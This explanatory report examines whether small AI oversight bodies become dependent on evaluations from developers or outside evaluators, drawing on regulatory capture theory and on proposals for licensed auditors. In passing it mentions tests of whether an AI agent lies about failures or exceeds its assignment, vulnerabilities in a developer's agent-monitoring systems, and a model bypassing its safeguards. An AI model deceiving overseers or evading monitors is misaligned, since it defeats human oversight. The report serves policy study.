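# Whether small AI oversight bodies come to depend on evaluations made by developers or outside organisations

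## What oversight bodies do with evaluations, and what dependence means

Governments and international organisations have set up bodies to oversee the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, or to inform those who oversee them. These bodies work largely from evaluations, which are structured tests or reviews of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer's safeguards work. Developers carry out most of the evaluations on public record. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, and attributes 68% of them to the companies' own staff. Lawmakers often require only self-assessment. Of 136 provisions across the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow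 assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

Many oversight bodies have few staff and little money, so they use other people's evaluations and may come to depend on them. If a body cannot check an evaluation, the supplier may shape the body's decisions, whatever its legal powers, by choosing which risks to measure, how thoroughly to look for them and what to report.

Oversight bodies differ in what they can do. A regulator can demand information and enforce duties. One example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. A testing institute without such powers examines models that companies agree to share. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both work this way. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*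 states that the institute's mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most capable systems are. An international secretariat is the permanent staff that serves a treaty, panel or international body and prepares the documents its members use to make decisions.

### The kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures how well a model performs certain tasks. A tester might give the model several hundred graduate-level science questions and mark its answers. Some capability tests involve people. In a human uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it with only internet search, and researchers compare the results.

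A propensity evaluation, or test of behaviour, measures how likely a model is to act in a certain way, rather than whether it is able to. A tester might give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) a routine office job and watch whether it lies about a failure or does things nobody assigned. In a test of safeguards, the tester tries to get past the developer's protections. The tester might rephrase a request for weapons instructions many times and count how often the model complies. These distinctions follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

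A review of company practice examines the developer itself. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

Evaluators need more from the developer for some evaluations than for others. Anyone with an ordinary account can run a capability test on a released model. Outsiders can test an unreleased model, or review a company's security practices, only if the company agrees or the law compels it. This access matters because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues, harm can arise from models that a company never releases, and even rigorous tests of individual models cannot by themselves settle whether a company's safety claims are true.

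### Seven steps from test to decision

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes evaluation as involving parties with different goals, information and rights to decide. There are seven steps between a concern about an AI system and a decision about it, and control can pass from one party to another at each step.

An evaluation starts with someone choosing the question it should answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they do anything else, because the purpose shapes every later choice. A legislature can set the question in law, and an institute or research group can set its own. For tests before release, the developer often chooses. One of the company safety frameworks rated in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides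 for outside stress-testing of safeguards only where the company itself thinks a release warrants it.

The evaluator then needs access, which covers what it may see and use, and for how long. Developers control access to everything beyond the public product unless a law requires them to grant it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment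 to fit that time, then received four days. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

The AI Office has stronger powers, at least on paper. The AI Act lets the Commission access models through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the Commission's draft rules extend this to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have.

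Building the test is a larger job than writing questions. Its makers have to work out how a harm might occur, turn that into tasks, find methods that draw out the model's full ability, and set the marking criteria. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements: a government institute builds the test alone, it builds the test jointly with contracted experts, a funder pays a third party to build it independently, or the developer builds it. An institute working alone is more independent and can use classified material, but it needs substantial resources to do so. A developer already has the expertise and access to the model, but it also has a reason to prefer a test that its product will pass.

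Whoever runs the test needs access to the model, computing power and the skill to get the model's best performance, because poor prompting can make a capable system look harmless. The same can happen if the provider serves a degraded version of the model, for instance through a faulty configuration. The network's guidance warns of this and recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's reported scores or with other published evaluations. This is sensible quality control, but where nobody else has published, it means judging the outside test against the developer's own figures.

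Somebody has to interpret a score, for example by judging whether a given result on a virology test means that a novice could do harm. Thurnherr and colleagues note that accurate interpretation can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed, which gives an advantage to whoever built it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes how companies' own teams typically assess the capability first and then the measures against it, with outsiders in a complementary role. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined. An official who has only the summary cannot easily tell what those limits are.

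Whether an evaluation is published often depends on the contract between the developer and the evaluator. Developers usually grant non-public access under individually negotiated terms that outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, while other evaluations may appear only as a few lines in a system card. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on to other groups by default, so an oversight body may never hear of a problem already reported to the developer.

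The last step is to act on the evaluation. The developer can change the model or delay its release, a regulator can order it to, and an institute without that power can only advise. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public responses to outside findings. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly tied to the finding. They documented that policymakers had made some use of 40 of 211 adverse findings, and had taken binding action in one case. Companies may fix problems without announcing it, so these figures cover only visible responses.

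An oversight body can take part in a step of an evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on, meaning computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In a joint exercise of the international network in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but nothing in the records indicates that Kenya ran a model. The AI Office instead ran tests that others had designed. In the twelve African evaluation projects that the paper also studied, authority over the design alone never brought more than partial independence. The paper concedes that this finding follows partly from its definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also concedes that twelve cases show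 a pattern rather than a statistical result.

### Using, relying and depending

An oversight body should not ignore the evaluations that others send it, and reading them does not make it dependent. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that a new model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and hand over the study behind the claim.

The regulator uses the study without depending on it if its other evidence would be enough to justify the decision.

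A regulator relies on a study if it could not justify its decision without the study but could still check the work. To check it, the regulator's staff, or experts they hire without asking the developer, must be able to repeat enough of the study to catch a serious error before the decision is due. The regulator must also be able to reject the conclusion and give reasons. A regulator that can do these things may sensibly choose not to most of the time.

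An oversight body depends on a study if it could neither check the study nor reach a different conclusion without the supplier's cooperation. Thurnherr and colleagues pose a similar test for governments that let companies build evaluations: if the evaluation did not work, could a public body detect this, and how long would it take? Outsiders cannot always tell whether a body is dependent without finding out what it could do if it tried. Adan and colleagues say that the division of work in the Kenyan case does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation independently.

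A legal power to compel access frees a regulator from needing the developer's goodwill, but does little to reduce its dependence if it lacks staff who know how to use that access. Where the law requires the developer to demonstrate safety, a regulator can reject a weak study without running its own, although this only lets it conclude that the company has not made its case, not that the model is dangerous. The grade applies to a particular question at a particular time. An office might merely use a company's figures on hacking skills, which it can test itself on the released product, yet depend entirely on the company to learn what its unreleased models do in-house. If the office's access lapses before the next model arrives, it may move from reliance to dependence even if its staff and mandate stay the same.

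Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, ranked by how little the auditor relies on the company's word, and auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. If they are right, an oversight body that accepts an audit today also relies on some of what the company told the auditor.

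### Who supplies the analysis

A developer evaluation is one the company carries out on its own system, so an oversight body that depends on it has only the word of the party with the most to gain. An outside evaluation comes from an organisation that is neither the developer nor the oversight body, and it is commissioned if the developer arranges it, pays for it, or both. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or pays for the work. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a similar concern from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. The companies describe modest aims for such work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third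 party evaluations* (2026) presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum describes them as a way to confirm claims and supplement expertise. An oversight body that depends on these evaluations may therefore get a second opinion on the developer's question without getting an answer to its own.

An evaluator independent of both the developer and the oversight body does not have to please a client, but it may still need the developer's goodwill. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. According to NPR, it has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An oversight body that cannot check METR's work depends on METR much as it would depend on a developer, although METR has no product to defend.

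Calling a body dependent does not imply that its supplier is biased or acting in bad faith. A body can depend for years on an honest supplier that never gives it a wrong figure. Errors can also occur without any motive. In the 2025 joint exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of authority caused this, but they observe that the people best placed to notice had the least control over the scoring tools. A dependent body is in the same position, and if a figure is wrong, the body will probably find out from the supplier or by luck.

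### Four positions and what divides them

Some scholars argue that small regulators gradually come to depend on industry, because companies hold the facts and can supply more analysis than a small staff can work through. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the resulting control over decisions "information capture". Supporters of licensing want governments to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems or developers against set criteria. Others want governments to run the evaluations themselves, with their own experts and equipment. Still others argue that a treaty secretariat can stay small if it draws on outside experts, much as the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on writers from universities, research institutes and independent posts.

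The disagreement depends on four questions. The first is what oversight bodies can test without developers' help. If they can test a good deal, there is less reason to fear for small regulators, and government testing looks more practical. The second is whether findings differ according to who produces the evaluation. If they hardly differ, dependence does less harm than its critics suppose. The third is which evaluations influence debate and decisions, since ministers may act on a company's system card even if their government has built an excellent laboratory. The fourth is which safeguards keep supplied evaluations reliable. Licensing and the small secretariat both require a public body to trust work it did not do, so both depend on those safeguards.

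## The argument that small regulators become dependent on industry information

The legal scholar Louis Jaffe raised the worry in 1954 that companies can sway a regulator through the information they give it. James Landis, reporting to the US president-elect in 1960, compared the daily effect of industry's submissions on an agency to machine-gun fire. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, developed these remarks into a theory. Her main example is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes hundreds of rules a year, most of them about technical matters that companies understand better than anyone else.

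### How information capture works

According to Wagner, information capture can develop even when officials are determined to resist it and companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Older theories of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry instead of the public, rely on corrupt motives, such as an official's hope for a job in the industry or a politician's desire for campaign money.

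Wagner's account starts with the lack of any limit on what people may submit to US agencies. An agency that proposes a rule must invite comments from anyone interested and consider what it receives, however numerous, long or technical the comments are, and the senders pay nothing towards the cost of reading them. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages in a brief and the minutes of oral argument, so lawyers have to decide what matters before they file. Wagner calls the lack of such limits "filter failure", a phrase from a 2008 speech by Clay Shirky. The filters she has in mind would still let information through, but senders would have to sort and condense it instead of leaving that work to the reader.

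Court review encourages both companies and agencies to write more. A company can generally sue over a rule only on points that somebody raised in the comment period, and judges tend to disregard comments that are too general. A careful lawyer therefore raises every plausible objection in detail and attaches supporting documents. Agencies respond at length because judges may reject a rule if the agency left a significant comment unanswered. Wagner found no case in which judges rejected a rule for being too long or too hard to follow.

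The agency also has good reason to consult companies before it publishes a draft, because it may have to repeat the comment process if it later changes the proposal substantially. Companies know the most and are the most likely to sue, so consulting them early helps the agency publish a draft that is nearly final. The law generally does not require it to put these early contacts on the public record.

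All this makes taking part expensive. Environmental groups have small budgets and a stake in almost every EPA rule, while a company cares about a few rules and already knows how its own plants work. As the issues become more technical, the groups also find it harder to show donors and journalists why a rule matters. Some of them drop out, and the agency loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were weak. Officials then have a one-sided record, a deadline and threats of litigation from industry, and conceding many of the details is often the quickest way to finish the rule.

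### The evidence from environmental rules

Wagner illustrates this with a mid-1990s rule on tanks that hold toxic chemicals at petrochemical plants. The EPA required tight seals on most tanks and had to decide how companies should check them for wear. It asked for an employee to look at the seals once a year, though it could have demanded continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could grant itself two 30-day extensions. Companies kept the inspection records on site and did not have to file them with any agency.

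Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on this part of the rule, along with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The full rule ran to 223 pages, and the agency had to respond to more than a hundred disputed issues. The final text of the rule does not explain the lenient inspections or indicate that anyone objected to them. Wagner suspects that the critics could not keep up and that officials gave way on points where industry could claim to know better. Her explanation fits her theory, but she infers the cause from the outcome.

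Wagner's broader figures come mostly from a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, then unpublished, that she conducted with two colleagues. Before the EPA published a proposal, it recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, nine with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Wagner writes that industry had more than seven hundred times as many contacts as public interest groups, but these averages give a ratio of about 220. Industry then sent over 76% of the formal comments and took part in every rule. Public interest representatives, among whom she counts state and local regulators, sent 5% and took part in fewer than half. Between the proposal and the final rule, the EPA made on average more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it.

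Other studies she cites found a similar imbalance in participation. Cary Coglianese found that businesses took part in 96% of significant hazardous-waste rules and national environmental groups in 44%. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business interests sent 57% of the comments on forty little-noticed rules from four agencies.

The evidence that industry takes part more is stronger than the evidence that its submissions change the rules, because a count of changes does not show how much each one mattered or whether it corrected a real mistake. Wagner acknowledges that the importance of the concessions "remains to be seen". She also says that nobody can separate the effects of information capture from those of shrinking budgets, low morale and interference from the White House. She does not claim that information capture affects every rule. When a rule attracts press attention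 and well-matched opponents, the opponents compete to make their case clearly and so filter much of the information themselves.

### Help that changes what officials work on

Wagner explains how a regulator loses control over decisions about a rule it has already chosen to write. A theory of lobbying partly explains how outside help could also affect which subjects the regulator chooses to write rules about.

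*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists in the US Congress mainly supply labour, policy analysis and political intelligence to allied legislators who are short of time. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. On this account, a legislator does more on the issue because the work has become easier, and her opinions stay the same.

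In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue and everything else she cares about. Lobbying can ease that limit in two ways. If a lobbyist hands over material for a speech she was going to give anyway, the legislator saves some time and may spend most of it on her other priorities. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. They think lobbying is more typically a matching grant, in which the help grows with the effort her own office puts into the issue. Progress on that issue then takes her less effort than progress on others.

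Suppose an official at a small AI institute has 160 working hours in a month. Each review takes her 20 hours, and she completes four on models' hacking skills and four on how chatbots affect lonely users. A developer then offers a well-documented set of hacking tests and an engineer to work alongside her, which cuts a hacking review to ten hours. A loneliness review now takes as much time as two hacking reviews instead of one. She might do six hacking reviews and five on loneliness, which is more of both. If she regards the two subjects as nearly interchangeable, she might instead do twelve and two. She would then do half as many loneliness reviews as before, even though her view of each subject's importance hasn't changed.

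Political scientists still take the theory seriously. In a paper on trade policy, Serlin and You (2026) say that the rival view of lobbying as an exchange of favours conflicts with much of the evidence, and present the subsidy theory as an alternative. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, had already extended the theory to legislators who challenge government agencies' decisions. Legislators have little capacity and weak incentives to mount such challenges. But both papers are about lobbying, and neither tests what happens when a regulator receives technical evaluations from a company.

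The theory is also hard to apply to regulators, because Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help their allies and not their opponents, and a regulator is supposed to be neither. It can still apply where a regulator and a company want the same thing. A developer and a government institute may both want to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the developer has reason to help with that work. It has less reason to help with a study that might make its main consumer product look bad.

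### The argument applied to AI

An AI developer controls more of the evidence than a chemical company does. Inspectors can measure pollution outside the factory fence, but an unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer also holds the logs of how people use its products. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that this leaves companies in control of oversight. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, she writes, and most of the researchers who could evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Academics often need corporate partnerships to get enough computing power, and she argues that this affects which questions they ask.

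Hatheway applies the same reasoning to CAISI, the US testing office. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She accepts that its security evaluations may be rigorous but denies that they are independent of industry influence. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no example of CAISI changing a finding or dropping a subject to suit a company. CAISI's focus on security could equally reflect what the government wants from it.

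The argument for AI can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge an advanced AI system, an oversight body needs evidence that only the developer can produce or allow others to produce.
2. The developer largely chooses what to supply, and it can supply more material than a small staff can check.
3. A small staff cannot check everything it receives and also pursue its own questions.
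4. Supplied analysis makes some subjects cheaper to work on, so staff time moves towards them.
5. Nobody else has the access, skill and money to challenge the developer's evidence regularly.

Therefore, a small oversight body will tend to ask the questions that developers have equipped it to answer, and will not be able to check the answers. If so, it depends on the developers in the sense defined earlier.

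The second premise, which comes from environmental rules, applies only partly to AI. The EPA received too much information because companies were preparing to sue, and nobody has to build a court record to influence an institute that has no power to regulate. Outside evaluators of AI often have too little information and time. Wagner's theory allows for this, since she also counts secrecy among the barriers that can shut people out. But page limits and summaries would do little to help an institute that cannot examine the model. Oversight of AI could suffer from both problems, with long reports on the tests that a company chose to run and hardly any information on anything else.

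AI developers have more influence than lobbyists in one respect. Hall and Deardorff point out that a lobbyist cannot take resources away from an unfriendly legislator's office. A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. An institute that has built its programme around early access to new models would lose much of its work, and its staff know this even if no company ever threatens to withdraw access.

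The fifth premise is open to doubt because developers compete with one another. A rival company has the skill to find flaws in a safety claim and may have a commercial reason to do so. Wagner herself suggests that regulators could set powerful companies against each other to deal with excess information. However, a rival usually has no more access to an unreleased model than the regulator has, and companies that use similar methods may not want to draw attention to a shared weakness.

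### What would count as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people are far too quick to conclude that a regulator has been captured. After a financial crisis or an oil spill, commentators point to friendly relations between officials and industry and treat a plausible explanation as proven. Many scholars have done much the same with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised a company president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, predicting that it would come to share the railroads' views. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter is evidence only of what one interested man predicted, not of what the commission did.

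They ask for evidence of three things before anyone calls a regulator captured: that the industry intended to bend policy, that policy moved in its favour, and that the public interest suffered. Wagner does not provide all three. Her figures suggest that rules moved towards industry, but she does not try to show that each change harmed the public, and under her theory capture does not require intent. The case against CAISI so far meets none of the three conditions.

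A defender of the argument can reply that calling a body dependent is different from accusing those who supply its information of dishonesty. An investigator can establish dependence by examining the body's staff, access and equipment, without showing what a company wanted or whether a decision was bad.

This reply makes the claim easier to prove but less alarming. If developers' evaluations are accurate and cover the right subjects, a dependent body may still make good decisions. To show that dependence does harm, critics need separate evidence that the findings it receives are skewed or incomplete. A later section discusses studies of drug trials and of the weedkiller glyphosate that bear on this question.

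Carpenter and Moss also warn that claims of capture often come with demands to abolish the regulator, when reform might have worked. The argument about dependence does not support such demands, because a government that closed its AI institute would know less about the models and would have to rely even more on what the companies published.

### Why regulators need what companies know

Coglianese, whose figures Wagner uses, also argues for closer contact with industry. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argue that companies are often the best source of information on the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them. When Firestone tyres began to fail, for example, US road safety officials needed to know how far the failures were due to heat, low pressure, the design of the tyre or the vehicle. Companies readily share information that flatters them,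 but regulators have difficulty getting the rest.

Coglianese and colleagues treat a regulator's efforts to get information from industry as a strategic game. An industry may benefit if all its members stay silent, but one company may gain by talking, so regulators can try to persuade individual companies to talk. In some cases, they argue, the public may even benefit from a relationship with a single company that looks like capture, provided that the regulator learns enough to write a better rule. Full transparency can discourage companies from talking, because they may not want competitors and critics to read what they tell an official. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep some contacts out of public view.

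This argument clearly applies to AI. A developer might tell a government institute in confidence that a model had bypassed its safeguards during an internal test, and the institute could then look for the same behaviour in other companies' models. If the institute immediately published every such report, the developer's lawyers might advise against sending one.

Wagner's later paper, *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence* (2016), responds to a similar argument by the scholar Laurence Tai, who wanted regulators to start from rules that industry dislikes so that companies would produce information to change them. Wagner agrees that companies hold valuable information, but objects that much of what they submit is unreliable without being fraudulent, and that screening it can take more of a regulator's resources than the information is worth. Companies' estimates of what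 a rule will cost them are typically about double the true figure. For example, early estimates for a workplace standard on vinyl chloride exceeded $1 billion, but a later survey put the actual cost at between $228 million and $278 million. The regulators learned of the overestimates only after they had made their decisions.

Confidentiality makes a company's evidence even harder to check, because academics, rivals and campaigners cannot look for mistakes that officials may miss. This is much less of a problem for a large agency with its own laboratory than for an office with a handful of technical staff. There is therefore a good case for some secrecy where the body can test what the company tells it, or can show the material to independent experts who also keep it confidential. A small body that can do neither learns more by accepting confidential information, but becomes more dependent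 on the company that provides it.

### What to expect if the argument is right

If the analysis that developers supply steers a small body's attention, the body's work should change when that analysis does. The best evidence would come from cases where a company starts or stops helping with a subject while the government's priorities stay the same. Finding that an institute mostly studies cyber and biological risks would not be enough, since its government may care most about those. If a company stops helping, supporters of government testing expect a capable institute to keep working on the subject by other means, but if the dependence argument is right, most of the work should stop.

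The argument implies that more reports from licensed outside evaluators will do little to help a regulator decide, despite their supporters' expectations, unless the regulator also gets more people to check them. Otherwise it may only come to depend on evaluators instead of developers. For treaty secretariats, the argument implies that even distinguished outside experts will fall back on company documents wherever they lack access of their own.

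Small regulators will probably also depend most on industry information for dull technical details, such as how much a model can change before the developer must test it again. These details are comparable to the yearly inspection of a tank seal. Officials will probably find it easier to get a second opinion on subjects that attract journalists, campaigners and rival companies.

The argument would be much weaker if small bodies, using their own staff or experts they had chosen, regularly caught serious errors in developers' evaluations in time to change a decision. It would also be weaker if bodies with many technical staff challenged developers no more often than bodies with few, given similar access and evidence.

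## The argument for licensed outside evaluators

Supporters of licensing agree that a small public body cannot check every evaluation it receives, but argue that it does not need to. An authority that oversees company accounts leaves the checking to auditors. It decides what the accounts must show and who may audit them, and it can bar auditors who do the job badly. In the same way, a government could decide what AI developers must achieve, license private organisations to test whether they achieve it, and make developers submit to the tests. An evaluator that let a dangerous model through would risk losing its licence and therefore its business, so it would have a reason to be careful even when no official was watching. An office of twenty people might in this way oversee evaluators that together employ hundreds of specialists.

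Licensing could also remove some of the causes of dependence on developers. A developer could not withdraw access from a licensed evaluator without breaking the law. The evaluator's specialists would read the long technical submissions that overwhelm an oversight body's small staff. If officials doubted a finding, they could ask a second licensed evaluator to examine the same model, so they would still rely on evaluators but not on any single one.

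### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give a detailed version of the argument, which they first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, a developer that such a system would regulate. They think governments have so far failed to deal with two problems at once.

Hadfield and Clark call the first problem a technical deficit. Legislators can write that a model must be safe, but they and their agencies struggle to turn this into technical requirements. This is especially hard for machine-learning systems, because they derive their own rules from data and people use them for purposes their designers never considered. Governments have therefore mostly left the details to non-governmental standards organisations. Hadfield and Clark argue that this creates a democratic deficit, because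 many of the details are choices about values, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable in return for a more useful product. Voters cannot remove an industry committee that makes these choices badly.

They propose dividing the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets the outcomes, either as a figure, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank's system may approve, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences. A firm that wants to regulate hiring software, for example, must show that its methods prevent the discrimination the government has prohibited. Employers who use such software must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one. The private regulator can write rules, monitor its clients and penalise them. It might also build new tools, such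 as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. The government audits the private regulators against the outcomes it set, and makes rules to keep them honest and competing with one another.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of regulation, which they think governments are unlikely to develop themselves. They also expect private regulators to work internationally, with licences from many governments. A small country could then use a firm that it could not have afforded to build alone, or recognise a standard that a private regulator had tested elsewhere.

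The system works best where the government can count the outcomes. If the banks under a private regulator keep approving fraudulent payments, officials will see it in the figures without understanding the banks' software. Rare disasters are too infrequent to judge regulators this way. Suppose a government wants each private regulator to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe among the AI models it supervises at one in a thousand. A regulator that achieves this has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, but one whose models carry ten times the risk still has about a 90% chance. Officials would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which regulator deserved its licence. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would take much of the technical knowledge that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary. Hadfield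 and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every case.

### What an audit would tell an outsider

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues focuses on the most advanced developers. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their job would be narrower than that of private regulators, because they would not write the rules or impose penalties. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, which could gain business from the proposal.

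The audits would cover deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended harmful behaviour, the theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. To do this, auditors would need to look beyond a single model to the company's computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Depending on the audit, they might examine a model's internal workings and training, the company's use of computing power, and its committees' records. They might also interview staff.

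The paper's four levels of assurance differ in what they let a reader conclude. Suppose an official receives a level 1 audit which found that a model refused requests for weapons instructions. She can conclude that this version behaved well in these tests, if the company gave the auditors accurate information. She would still know little about whether the company protects the model from theft or uses a riskier model internally. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and examine the company as a whole, so she could also draw conclusions about its general practices. Level 3 would strengthen these conclusions, and level 4 would also let her rule out serious deception by the company.

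Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for developers of advanced models in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even a good audit can quickly go out of date, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They therefore want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. An official with little technical training would then not have to work out for herself whether an audit still applied.

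They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit body that inspects the auditors of public companies. This new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A small government office would then have to supervise one specialist body instead of a whole profession.

### What the laws require

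A complete licensing system must require developers to undergo assessment and give a public authority the power to decide who may assess them. As of October 2026, no enacted US law listed by Kalkar and colleagues did both for developers of advanced models.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Duty on developers | Who approves assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | None | Government Operations Agency |
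| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | None | Auditors register with the same agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | None; voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | No authority named |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | None; study only | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | Assessment of very large frontier developers every six months | Department of Commerce |
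| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft of June 2026 | Audits of frontier models every six months | CAISI |

California's SB 813 creates the title "independent verification organisation" (IVO) but does not oblige anyone to hire one. The enacted text, as shown on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how organisations qualify. Applicants must propose their own tests and methods, and the agency must consider whether the applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example because of a conflict of interest or false statements in an audit report.

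The law gives the agency less information than a supervisor would want. Each IVO must send it a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance changes, but the report need not include its audit findings. The act also appropriates no money. An earlier version, found in the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a dedicated AI commission that could charge IVOs fees to cover its costs. The legislature instead gave the work to an existing agency and dropped the fees.

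AB 1405 applies more widely, to audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. From January 2029, anyone who carries out such an audit in California must register with the agency. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a job where a financial or other interest is likely to impair their judgement. They must describe the limits of each audit and keep the records for ten years. To register, an auditor supplies a description of its services, any certifications it has and its operating procedures, which identifies it to the state but is much weaker evidence that it does the work well.

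Other laws can create the duty that these two leave out. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to obtain independent child safety audits. Developers may also volunteer for audits in the hope of protection in court. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The earliest versions of SB 813 went much further, requiring courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Connecticut's pilot, which allows the state to approve up to five IVOs, also gives verified companies some evidence to use in civil cases. This kind of protection encourages companies to seek audits, but it also makes a careless audit more harmful,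 because the injured person has to overcome it.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risks independently audited every year, by competent auditors with no financial ties to them. However, Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that decides in advance who is competent. Without one, a regulator that doubts an audit may have to dispute the auditor's qualifications after the audit is done. Virginia has only asked its Technology and Science Commission to study whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be feasible and useful.

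Both federal proposals combine regular assessments with licences, but neither was law in October. The draft Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An evaluator that was merely careless would then have little to fear from the courts, so the threat of losing its licence would matter more. That threat would work only if CAISI, which would grant the licences, could recognise careless work.

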